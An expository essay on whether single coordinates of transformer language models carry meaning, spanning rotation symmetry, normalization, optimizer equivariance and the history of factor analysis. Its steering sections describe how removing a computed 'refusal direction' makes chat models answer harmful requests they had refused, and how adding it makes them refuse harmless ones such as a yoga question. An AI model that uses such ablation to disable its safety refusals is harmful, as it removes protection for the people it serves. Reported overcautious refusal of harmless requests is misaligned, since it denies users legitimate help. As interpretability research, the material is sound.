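# Whether individual coordinates of a language model carry meaning, and what that implies for steering safety behaviour

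## What it means for a coordinate to carry meaning

Large language models represent each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that revise these lists layer by layer to predict the next token. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, disagree about whether a single position in the list, called a coordinate, carries meaning. Some look for coordinates that each track something recognisable, such as sentiment or grammatical number. Others hold that information lies in combinations of coordinates, and that a single coordinate is as arbitrary as a grid line on a map, which could have been drawn at another angle.

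The disagreement now matters for AI safety because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers can suppress or trigger that refusal by altering the numbers inside a model while it runs. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) report that altering only about half of the coordinates preserves most of the effect in four open-weight models. They interpret this as a sign that the coordinates are not arbitrary. These models may indeed store refusal in particular coordinates, which would help auditors find it and attackers disable it. But the result may instead come from the choice of axes, since any list of numbers has larger and smaller entries, and keeping the larger ones preserves most of the list's total magnitude. Deciding between these explanations requires some geometry and a stricter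 definition of "meaning".

### The residual stream

A token enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. Such a list is a vector: it marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Each layer then applies two blocks, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe in detail. The attention block brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The feed-forward block (many papers call it the MLP) transforms the vector of one token on its own. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it:

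after attention: x + Attention(x, vectors of earlier tokens) = x′

after the layer: x′ + FeedForward(x′)

When the last layer has finished, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. A block "reads" from the stream by multiplying it with a matrix, which takes weighted sums of its coordinates, and "writes" by adding its result back in. Layers pass information to each other only through this stream. The stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

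### Coordinates, directions and rotations

A coordinate is one numbered position in the stream. A direction is a set of weights, one per coordinate, and a vector's value along that direction is the weighted sum. Every coordinate is therefore also a direction, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on the rest, but most directions mix many coordinates. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers can test coordinates one at a time because a model has a finite number of them. It also notes that there are infinitely many directions, and that their weights have to come from outside the model, for instance from a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors.

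Researchers use the word "neuron" differently. Mueller and colleagues apply it to any coordinate of any internal vector. Ferrando and colleagues reserve it for values inside the feed-forward block after the activation function, which acts on each number separately, and call the entries of other vectors "units" or "dimensions". The narrower use is safer because the activation function distinguishes the feed-forward axes from other directions in the same space, while the residual stream's axes have no such special status.

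To see what a change of axes does, take a residual stream with just two coordinates and the vector (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. Now lay a second pair of axes over the same plane, turned by about 53 degrees, so that the new first axis points along (0.6, 0.8) and the new second axis along (−0.8, 0.6). The point has not moved, but its description has:

first new coordinate: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5

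second new coordinate: −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0

The point at (3, 4) has coordinates (5, 0) on the new axes, and the point at (4, −3) has coordinates (0, −5). Both points are still at distance 5 from the origin, and the distance between them is still √50. A change of axes that preserves all lengths and angles is called a rotation. A set of axes is called a basis, and the model's native basis is the set of axes in which it stores its weights, with one axis per coordinate.

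Rotating the axes can change how many coordinates a vector uses. The vector (3, 4) uses both of its native coordinates, but if the axes are rotated so that one points along the vector, it becomes (5, 0) and uses only one. A claim that a signal is "sparse" or "concentrated" in a few coordinates is therefore true only relative to a particular set of axes.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues saw no reason to prefer the residual stream's native axes to any others, because one could rotate the stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. In their terms, the stream has no privileged basis. A privileged basis is one whose axes differ measurably from randomly rotated axes. A person may or may not be able to interpret a privileged basis.

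### Steering and the refusal direction

Steering means changing a model's internal vectors during a run so that its output moves toward or away from some property. The usual tool is a steering vector, a direction that the researcher adds to the residual stream or removes from it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard recipe for refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged the residual stream over each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gave them a candidate refusal direction for every layer and token position, and they kept the one that steered best on separate validation prompts.

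In the two-coordinate model, suppose harmful requests average (5, 6) and harmless ones (2, 2). The refusal direction is the difference, (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. Adding (3, 4) to the vector of a harmless request moves it toward the harmful average and should provoke a refusal. To suppress refusal, one subtracts from each vector its component along the refusal direction. For the vector (4, 7), that component has length 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8, and subtracting it leaves (4, 7) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6).

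Arditi and colleagues tested both removing and adding the refusal direction in 13 open chat models. With the direction removed, the models answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. With it added, they refused harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Later work questions whether a single direction is enough to describe refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) replaces the one direction with a subspace of several, of which the plain average is the simplest case. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes in its title that a single direction accounts for refusal. The averaged direction is best treated as one effective way to control refusal, perhaps among several.

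In the turned axes, the removal takes (8, 1) to (0, 1), setting one coordinate to zero, whereas in the native axes it changed both coordinates. The resulting vectors are the same, so removing a whole direction is the same operation in any axes. But "change only the second coordinate" describes different operations in the native and turned axes. Researchers can therefore use ordinary steering without taking a position on whether coordinates are special. They do have to take one when they steer through a chosen subset of coordinates, and the results may depend on the axes in which they chose the subset.

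### Four claims about an axis

Someone who says that coordinate 412 carries meaning may have any of four things in mind.

The claim may be statistical, meaning that values on the native axes are distributed differently from values on randomly drawn axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this with kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that equals 3 for a Gaussian. If every feature pointed in a random direction, each would spread over all coordinates, and the entries of a vector would look like Gaussian draws. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far above 3, but randomly rotating the same vectors brought it to almost exactly 3.

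Saying that coordinates carry meaning may also mean that independently trained models arrive at the same axes. Coordinate 412 of one model may correspond to coordinate 97 of another, so researchers pair each coordinate with its best match in the other model and measure how good the matches are. They can do this without knowing what any axis stands for. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) contrasts a "convergent basis hypothesis", on which networks share axes, with an "arbitrary basis hypothesis", on which they share a geometry but not its axes. Image-recognition networks with different starting weights, architectures or training data shared axes more than chance would predict.

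To make a claim about a coordinate's content, a researcher has to say that its axis lines up with a feature people can name, such as sentiment or number agreement, and supply labels for that feature.

The causal claim is that changing the coordinate changes what the model does. Mueller and colleagues give the standard measure, the indirect effect, which compares the model's output on a normal run with its output when the coordinate is set to another value.

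de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, separate recurrence from content and treat the two as independent. The same holds across all four claims. Kurtosis describes one model at a time, so a coordinate with extreme values may be a peculiarity of a single training run. The 2023 paper on privileged bases also leaves open what its extreme coordinates represent. Nor does an unremarkable kurtosis rule out structure: Elhage and colleagues note that aligned features would also give a value of 3 if their own activations happened to be Gaussian. An axis can recur because the models share an architecture and a training method, or because it tracks a regularity for which nobody has a name. In the other direction, one model may keep a nameable feature close to one coordinate while its neighbour spreads the same feature over hundreds.

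Knowing what activates a direction inside a model does not establish what amplifying it will do, though it is tempting to assume so in safety work. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) studied directions from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate an internal vector by combining a few of many learned directions. It sampled 100 directions from each layer of two Gemma-2 models and gave each two scores. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a direction match the tokens it is associated with in the model's vocabulary. The output score measures how much amplifying the direction makes the model produce those associated tokens. Directions rarely scored high on both. One responded reliably to the word "primary" (input score 0.82) but had an output score of practically zero, and strong amplification only made the model repeat "school".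 Another, associated with hair, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate amplification produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. These are learned directions rather than native coordinates, but the same mismatch could occur in native coordinates.

Redundancy can also leave a readable coordinate with little effect on the output. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a readable unit that separates function words like "the" from content words. Disabling it changed next-token predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, the usual unit of training loss, because training had spread the feature over many carriers. Finding little effect from disabling one coordinate is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the feature. The choice of measure matters too. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit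 of 17 models, reports that ranking neurons by how strongly they fire for a language gave a different order from ranking them by an estimate of how much they affect the loss.

A coordinate's causal effect on a model's behaviour does not establish what the coordinate represents. If many computations depend on that coordinate, disturbing it may stop the model from refusing because the model can no longer do much of anything coherently.

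### Units that respond to several things

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly so. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbouring features in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so reading one also picks up about 0.31 of the strength of an active neighbour. The network can tolerate this error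 if two features are seldom active together. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states more generally that, in this kind of model, the features a network represents can stay at right angles until they outnumber its dimensions, after which they must overlap. With more features than coordinates, not every feature can have its own coordinate, even in a privileged basis.

De Varda and colleagues argue that a coordinate can code for several things and still be meaningful, because it can favour some of them more than a random mixture of all coordinates would. Suppose a model has 1,000 coordinates, and a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, has a weight of 0.2 on one of them. Squared weights sum to 1, so 96 percent of the feature lies on the other coordinates. The same coordinate could have that weight in as many as 25 features at right angles to one another, which would make it highly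 mixed. Yet 0.2 is still well above the typical overlap between the feature and a random direction, which is about 1/√1000, or 0.03.

That comparison overstates how unusual the coordinate is, because an analyst who looks for a match will have picked the best of 1,000. The best of 1,000 randomly rotated axes would overlap with the feature by about 0.11. The coordinate's overlap is still twice that, compared with six times the naive baseline. De Varda and colleagues correct for this selection by choosing the best-matching axis afresh after each rotation, and they find a small but consistent advantage for the native axes of 12 language models.

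## What the mathematics of transformers and optimizers predicts

Native axes could differ from other axes because some operation inside the network, or some part of the training process, treats them differently. We can test each candidate algebraically by checking whether it commutes with rotation, meaning that rotating a vector before the operation gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. An operation that commutes with every rotation gives the native axes no special role.

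### Rotating the whole stream

Write one token's residual stream as a row of D numbers, x, and a rotation as a D × D matrix Q, so that the rotated vector is xQ. The transpose Qᵀ undoes the rotation, since QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can rotate the whole stream without changing a model's predictions, provided that every matrix touching the stream changes to match. Leaving normalization aside for a moment, the proof follows a token through the network:

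embedding: replace W_embed with W_embed Q, and the stream starts as xQ

reading: replace W_in with QᵀW_in, and the block receives (xQ)(QᵀW_in) = xW_in

writing: replace W_out with W_out Q, and the block's output z becomes zQ

adding: xQ + zQ = (x + z)Q

final scores: replace W_head with QᵀW_head, and (xQ)(QᵀW_head) = xW_head

The reading step cancels the rotation before anything else happens in the block, so attention and the feed-forward neurons work with exactly the same numbers as before. The activation functions, which act on one number at a time, therefore never receive a rotated vector.

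In the turned axes from the earlier example, the stream vector (3, 4) has coordinates (5, 0). A neuron that reads the stream with weights (2, 1) receives 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. In the turned axes its weights are (2, −1), and it still receives 5 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 10. If the block then writes (1, −2), the stream becomes (4, 2). In the turned axes the block writes (−1, −2) and the result is (4, −2), which is the same point.

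Each block adds its output to that of earlier blocks, so the same rotation Q must apply throughout the network. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, describes the symmetry as one coupled rotation of all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream. Engineers already use this symmetry in *QuaRot* (2024), which rotates trained models so that they lose less accuracy when their numbers are reduced to four bits each.

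A rotated copy of a chat model refuses the same requests as the original, but its refusal direction has different entries. Someone who sees only a model's outputs therefore cannot tell which axes it uses.

### From invertible maps to rotations

The argument so far works for any invertible matrix S in place of Q, with S's inverse in place of Qᵀ, because it doesn't rely on rotations preserving length. The stream could therefore also be stretched or skewed. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses this freedom to prove that an attacker who can query a model cannot recover its last matrix exactly, because many different matrices produce identical outputs.

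Normalization removes most of this freedom. Current transformers usually rescale the stream vector just before each block reads it, and many use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates:

RMSNorm(x) = x / √((x₁² + … + x_D²) / D)

The denominator in RMSNorm is the vector's length divided by √D. If we ignore the constant √D, normalization takes (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8). Suppose we stretch the vector before normalizing and undo the stretch afterwards. Doubling the first coordinate gives (6, 4), normalizing gives (0.83, 0.55), and halving the first coordinate gives (0.42, 0.55). This has the same direction as (0.6, 0.8) but only 0.69 of its length. For (4, 3), the same procedure gives 0.59 of the correct length. Because the error differs between vectors, no fixed matrix later in the network can correct it. A rotation Q preserves length, so RMSNorm(xQ) = RMSNorm(x)Q.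 Real implementations add a small constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero, but the equation still holds because the denominator still depends only on the length.

LayerNorm, the older method used in GPT-2, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, so (3, 4, 8) becomes (−2, −1, 3). This removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, 1), so (5, 5, 5) becomes (0, 0, 0). LayerNorm commutes only with rotations that keep this direction on the same line, and most rotations don't.

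*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) measured the effect of a change of axes that violates this condition. Flipping the signs of individual GPT-2 coordinates, which moves the all-ones direction, shifted the model's output scores by 105.8. In seven other models, changes of axes that are compatible with their normalization shifted the scores by at most about 0.0001, which is rounding error.

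LayerNorm's mean subtraction is still a poor explanation for special coordinates. It removes the all-ones direction, which has the same weight on every coordinate, so it favours none of them. Ashkboos and colleagues also show that the subtraction can be made redundant by subtracting the mean in advance from the embeddings and from everything the blocks write to the residual stream. The stream then always averages zero across its coordinates, so LayerNorm has nothing left to subtract. Any rotation of the stream, with the weights adjusted to match, then leaves the model's output unchanged.

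### Gains on single coordinates

Both kinds of normalization usually end by multiplying each coordinate by its own learned factor, called a gain. With gains of 2 and 1, the normalized vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.2, 0.8). This treats the native axes differently from others, but a reading matrix follows immediately and can absorb the gains. One multiplies each row of the matrix by the corresponding gain, then sets all the gains to 1. The resulting model computes the same function, and one can rotate it freely.

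Sweeney proves that if the gains stay where they are, the only changes of axes an RMSNorm model allows are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. The proof assumes that no two coordinates have equal gains at every normalization in the model, and a check of five public models found no such pair. The stored weights of these models therefore single out a set of axes, even though the function they compute does not.

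Gains that can be folded away after training may still have affected the model during it. While a model trains, each gain is an adjustable parameter for one coordinate, and changing it rescales that coordinate in everything the block reads. A model with folded gains has no such parameter, so training would change its weights differently. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, call the gains an "explicit basis alignment" and replace them with a single gain shared by all coordinates, which commutes with every rotation. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, would raise the same concern in models that apply it to the stream.

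### Rounding

The algebra treats numbers as exact, but computers store each coordinate in 16 or 32 bits and round it separately, so the rounding errors depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues credit Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein with the idea that this could lead to features of different sizes being stored on different coordinates. In one common 16-bit format, 1000 + 0.1 rounds to 1000, because representable numbers near 1000 are 0.5 apart. Keeping the large and small features on separate coordinates would avoid that loss.

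If a trained model depended on such an arrangement, rotating it should harm the model. Elhage and colleagues tried this on a model whose normalization had a single shared gain. On average, random rotations raised its test loss of 3.02 nats, but by far less than the loss varies between training runs with different random starts. The finished model therefore does not depend on rounding. Rounding could still have influenced training through the gradients, which span many orders of magnitude.

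### Gradient descent and Adam

Each training step computes the gradient, which lists how quickly the model's loss would change with each weight, and an optimizer uses it to update the weights. Let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream, with one column per coordinate, and let G be its gradient. Rotating the model by a rotation matrix Q leaves its loss unchanged, so when W becomes WQ, its gradient becomes GQ.

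Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient. In the rotated model, the new weights are

WQ − ηGQ = (W − ηG)Q

which are the rotated version of the new weights in the original model. If two training runs start as rotated copies of each other, they stay rotated copies at every step. This property is called rotation equivariance. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves it for gradient descent with momentum, which uses a weighted sum of past gradients, and shows that weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a common factor, does not disturb it.

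If the starting weights are independent Gaussian draws with equal variance, every rotated version of a starting point is as likely as the original. Under gradient descent with a single shared gain, equivariance makes every rotated version of the trained model equally likely too. Any difference between the native axes and randomly chosen ones should then be due to chance.

Most language models owe their weights to Adam or a close relative, which works on each weight separately. It keeps a running average of the weight's gradient, m, and another of the squared gradient, v. After a correction for the averages having started at zero, the step is

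m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. At the first step each average contains just one gradient, g, so the step is g divided by its own absolute value, which is 1 or −1. Every weight moves the same distance, however large or small its gradient was.

Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 1). Adam's first step is (1, 1). If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, so that they point along (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41) and Adam's step becomes (1, −1). In the original axes, that step is (1.41, 0). The gradient and the loss are the same in both cases, but the weights move in directions 45 degrees apart. Gradient descent would follow (3, 1) both times.

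Singh traces the failure to squaring individual entries, because squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Averaging the squares over all the weights fixes this. In the example, the squared gradients are 9 and 1 in the native axes and 8 and 2 in the rotated ones. The average is 5 in both cases, so both give the same step, which is (3, 1)/√5 in the native axes. The failure therefore comes from scaling each weight separately, not from adaptive scaling itself. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) finds that most optimizers in Adam's family also scale each coordinate separately.

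Singh trained pairs of small transformers that computed the same function at the start but whose attention heads were rotated copies of each other. Comparison pairs started with a difference of one part in ten million. After one step of Adam, the outputs of the rotated pairs had drifted apart ten thousand times further than those of the comparison pairs. Under gradient descent, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the comparison pairs. These rotations act inside the attention heads and not on the residual stream, but the algebra is the same.

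Adam commutes with signed permutations, which reorder coordinates and flip some of their signs. Per-coordinate gains allow the same changes of axes, so neither Adam nor the gains can favour coordinate 412 over coordinate 97 in advance. If some coordinates become prominent, which ones do and with which signs is a matter of chance, so researchers who match coordinates between models also have to allow for flipped signs. Sweeney relabelled the coordinates of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then tried to recover the original order from their activations. Matching on positive correlations alone recovered about half of the coordinates, and accepting negative correlations as well recovered all of them.

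If Adam favours the axes in which it keeps its running averages, keeping them in other axes should shift the preference to those axes. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces an optimizer based on this idea, OrthoAdam. It rotates each gradient with a fixed orthogonal matrix, applies Adam's rule in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back, as in the 45-degree example.

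### Muon, and the gap at the embeddings

Muon, a newer optimizer, computes one step for a whole weight matrix at a time. Any matrix amounts to a rotation, a set of stretches along perpendicular directions, and another rotation. Muon takes the running sum of gradients, M, and sets all the nonzero stretches to 1, which is called orthogonalizing the matrix. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, write the step as

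(MMᵀ)^(−1/2) M

Rotating the stream turns M into MQ. The product in brackets becomes MQQᵀMᵀ, which equals MMᵀ, so only the last factor changes and the new step is the old step times Q. Computers approximate this formula with a few rounds of the Newton–Schulz iteration, which combines terms such as M and MMᵀM. Each of these terms also gains exactly one Q on the right, so the approximation commutes with rotation too. Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, note that the property holds on both sides of the matrix, so it covers matrices that read from the stream as well as those that write to it.

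For a matrix with a single row, Muon simply scales the gradient to length 1. The gradient (3, 1) then gives these first steps, leaving out learning rates:

| Optimizer | Step computed in the native axes | Step computed in the turned axes, then turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Adam with one shared scale | (1.34, 0.45) | (1.34, 0.45) |
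| Muon | (0.95, 0.32) | (0.95, 0.32) |

Developers have used Muon for some of the largest open models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, but they seldom use it for every weight. According to *MuonIO* (2026), standard implementations still use AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the embedding table and the output matrix. Developers usually train biases and normalization gains with Adam as well, because these are vectors rather than matrices.

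Part of the reason is speed, since Park and colleagues found that orthogonalizing the embedding layers slowed training by a further 6 percent. Lau and Su add that the Newton–Schulz iteration has difficulty accurately handling these matrices, which have a row for every token in the vocabulary.

Each row of the embedding table belongs to a token and each column to a coordinate of the stream. The table has a rotation symmetry across its columns but not across its rows, where a rotation would blend different tokens. Adam breaks the column symmetry. Because the embedding is the first thing any token contributes to the stream, a preference for certain axes could enter at the start. Muon would not necessarily remove this preference, because treating all axes alike does not by itself undo an alignment that comes from elsewhere.

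Lau and Su propose replacing Adam with rules that match the embedding table's symmetry. One rule rescales each token's row according to the row's length, which does not change when the columns are rotated. Park and colleagues keep Adam but insert a trainable matrix between the embedding table and the residual stream, and another before the output matrix, so the columns Adam works on are no longer the stream's coordinates.

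### What broken symmetry leaves open

An optimizer that does not commute with rotation can favour the native axes, but the algebra doesn't establish whether it will, or how. Kaul and colleagues found extreme values on a few coordinates in models trained with Adam and almost none in those trained with OrthoAdam. One might expect the opposite from the worked example, where Adam spread its step evenly over both native coordinates while the rotated version put the whole step on one. Evidently, we can't infer much from a single step about what accumulates over a long training run.

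Singh's results give another reason for caution, because knowing that an optimizer was equivariant, meaning that it treats all axes alike, was not enough to predict which solution it would reach. Singh tested how well optimizers reconstruct a simple hidden matrix from limited measurements. Gradient descent, Muon and two other equivariant methods all did better than Adam and four other coordinate-wise methods, but another equivariant method, which Singh designed, did worse than Adam.

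We can learn even less about meaning from the symmetry argument. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the coordinates with extreme values are by-products of the optimizer and represent nothing in the text, since the same ones stand out whatever the input. The argument can neither confirm nor refute this, because it does not depend on the training data. Adam would fail to commute with rotation even on random strings of characters, so that failure cannot show that a favoured axis stands for sentiment, refusal or anything else.

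## The dispute over rotation and simple structure in factor analysis

Psychologists faced the problem of arbitrary axes long before language models existed. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and from 1904 on Charles Spearman and his successors tried to find out why. Their method, factor analysis, describes each test score as a mixture of a few hidden variables called factors. The correlations between tests determine these factors only up to a rotation, so the same data are compatible with very different accounts of the mind. Unlike a language model, which has native axes that its optimizer may have favoured, a table of test scores has no native axes, so the analyst has to justify any choice of axes from the data or from outside evidence.

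### The factor model

With two factors, the model for one person's score on one test is

score = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + noise

A loading is a fixed number that measures how much a test score depends on a factor. The noise term covers measurement error and any skill that only that test requires. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, writes the model for all tests at once as x = Λξ + ε, where Λ is the table of loadings, ξ the list of factors and ε the noise.

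Now rotate the factors with a matrix T and rotate the loadings to match. Because TTᵀ is the identity matrix,

Λξ = (ΛT)(Tᵀξ)

Rotating the factors and their loadings together does not change the predicted scores, just as rotating a transformer's residual stream and all its matrices together does not change its outputs. If the original factors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the rotated factors are too. The correlations between tests, which depend on ΛΛᵀ, where Λ is the matrix of loadings, also stay the same.

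Suppose four tests have the loadings below. The last two columns come from turning the first two by 45 degrees.

| Test | General | Contrast | Verbal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Reading | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Block patterns | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Mazes | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

In the first pair of columns, every test draws on one general ability, and people also differ in whether they lean towards words or shapes. In the second pair, each test draws mainly on one of two separate abilities, and there is no general ability.

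The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed across the factors. For vocabulary and reading, the first pair of columns gives 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.62, and the second gives 0.85 × 0.71 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.62. For vocabulary and block patterns, both give 0.24. An analyst could not use correlations to choose between the two descriptions, however many people took the tests.

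Even after someone has chosen the axes, each person's factor scores remain uncertain. Each person in the example has four test scores but six unknowns (two factors and four noise terms). Peeters traces this problem to a review of Spearman's 1927 book and shows that it disappears as the number of tests grows without limit. Interpretability researchers do not face it when they read native coordinates, because they observe the residual stream directly.

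### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared how finely village schoolchildren could discriminate pitches, lights and weights with three ratings of their intelligence. The nine correlations averaged only 0.38. But errors of measurement weaken correlations, and his measurements were poor: the ratings of intelligence correlated with one another at 0.55 and the measures of discrimination at 0.25. Correcting for this gave

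0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1

Spearman concluded that what the ratings had in common was identical to what the senses had in common. At a preparatory school, he compared musical talent and pitch discrimination with four school subjects, and the corrected correlation again averaged 1.00.

He checked the correction on a case where he knew the answer. A man and a woman fired at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, while his hits correlated with hers at 0.52. The corrected correlation was again 1.00, as it should be for two people aiming at the same bands. This supports the correction for measurement error, but it does not show that a perfect corrected correlation comes from a single cause, because two measurements that share the same large set of causes would also correlate perfectly after correction.

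Spearman allowed for this when he attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He also found exceptions among closely related subjects. The corrected correlation between two Latin exercises and two French ones was 0.86, so performance in each language depended partly on something specific to that language.

His later argument relied on a pattern across the whole table of correlations. If one factor is the only thing that tests share, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 is the product of their loadings, a₁a₂. For any four tests, it follows that

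r₁₃r₂₄ − r₁₄r₂₃ = a₁a₃a₂a₄ − a₁a₄a₂a₃ = 0

Psychologists called such expressions tetrad differences and used them to test the single-factor hypothesis. In the four-test example, pairing vocabulary with reading and block patterns with mazes gives 0.62 × 0.62 − 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.34 rather than zero, so one factor is not enough. In real test batteries the differences were sometimes close to zero, and Spearman took this as proof of a general factor.

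### Thomson's dice

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, constructed data that passed Spearman's test for a general factor although they contained none. Each of his ten "tests" was a sum of dice, and two tests correlated if they shared dice. One test used 20 dice and another 21, with five in common, so their correlation was 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.244. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test, and the other 36 counted towards two to five tests each.

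Thomson then calculated the correlations for a second set of ten tests, in which 19 dice counted towards every test. The correlations for the two sets differed by 0.016 on average, and he estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand subjects to tell them apart. He and his students also threw the 145 dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and he applied Spearman's criterion to the totals. A value of 1 was supposed to indicate a general factor, and the dice averaged 1.04.

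Spearman answered with a comparison to prearranged cards and coins. Thomson conceded that he had not arranged the overlaps at random, but one arrangement that passes the test without a general factor was enough for his argument. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, since the mathematics left its existence "an entirely open question".

Thomson later developed this into a positive theory, in which the mind contains a great number of small causes, or "bonds", and each test draws on a random sample of them. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sets out the algebra. Suppose that one test draws on 64 percent of N bonds and another on 25 percent. On average they share 0.64 × 0.25 = 16 percent, and their correlation is

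0.16N / √(0.64N × 0.25N) = 0.4

One general factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 also gives a correlation of 0.4. In general, the square roots of the fractions behave exactly like loadings on a general factor, so the expected tetrad differences are zero.

Tredoux, who sides with Spearman, replies that a bond that can help with any test is a small piece of general ability. In his view, the fractions are loadings under another name. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) takes Thomson's alternative more seriously and credits him with seeing that the data never required Spearman's interpretation. The two sides can agree on every correlation and still disagree about whether thousands of small causes amount to one ability.

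A refusal direction raises a similar doubt, because subtracting one average activation from another always gives a single vector, whether the refusals come from one mechanism or many.

### Thurstone's clusters and zeros

Thurstone (1934), in *The Vectors of Mind*, his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, represented each test as an arrow. The angle between two arrows represents the correlation between the tests, and uncorrelated tests are at right angles. The correlations determine how many dimensions the arrows need and how they lie relative to one another, but not where to draw the axes. Thurstone compared asking how many factors there "really" are, when one suffices, to asking how many accelerations "really" move a particle, since a physicist can resolve one acceleration into components along any axes.

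Thurstone reanalysed nine intelligence tests that W. P. Alexander had given in Glasgow. Two factors accounted for most of the variance, and his procedure put the first axis through the middle of all nine tests, so that it resembled a general factor. But the tests, drawn as arrows, formed two clusters, one of five verbal tests and one of four performance tests such as mazes and picture completion. Because rotating the axes does not move the clusters, Thurstone proposed to define abilities by clusters, and described factors on arbitrary axes as "without fundamental psychological significance".

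Thurstone took the same approach to personality. When 1,300 people marked which of 60 adjectives they would use for someone they knew, five factors accounted for the correlations among the adjectives. He listed clusters of adjectives, such as "friendly", "congenial" and "generous", rather than naming the factors. The largest cluster consisted of insults, which suggests that the ratings reflected the raters' dislikes as well as the characters of the people they rated.

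Rotation doesn't change the clusters, but they depend on which tests are included. They also seldom lie at right angles, because mental tests nearly all correlate positively. In the four-test example, the two clusters are about 69 degrees apart, a correlation of 0.35 between the abilities. Thurstone accepted slanted axes as an interim description. In the long run he hoped for right-angled axes along the edge of the bundle of arrows, each corresponding to an independent genetic element. An axis through the middle forces some tests to have negative loadings on the other factors, and he could not make sense of a negative ability. He called the central axis "fictitious", though his address contains no genetic evidence for the axes he preferred.

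Thurstone's textbook *Multiple-Factor Analysis* (1947) gives a more exact rule, which Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, quote at length. One should choose the rotation that leaves each test with as few nonzero loadings as possible. Thurstone called the resulting pattern simple structure and listed five criteria for it. With k factors they are roughly as follows:

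- Every test has a zero loading on at least one factor.
- Every factor has at least k tests with zero loadings.
- For every pair of factors, several tests load on one and not on the other.
- For every pair, when there are four or more factors, many tests load on neither.
- For every pair, only a few tests load on both.

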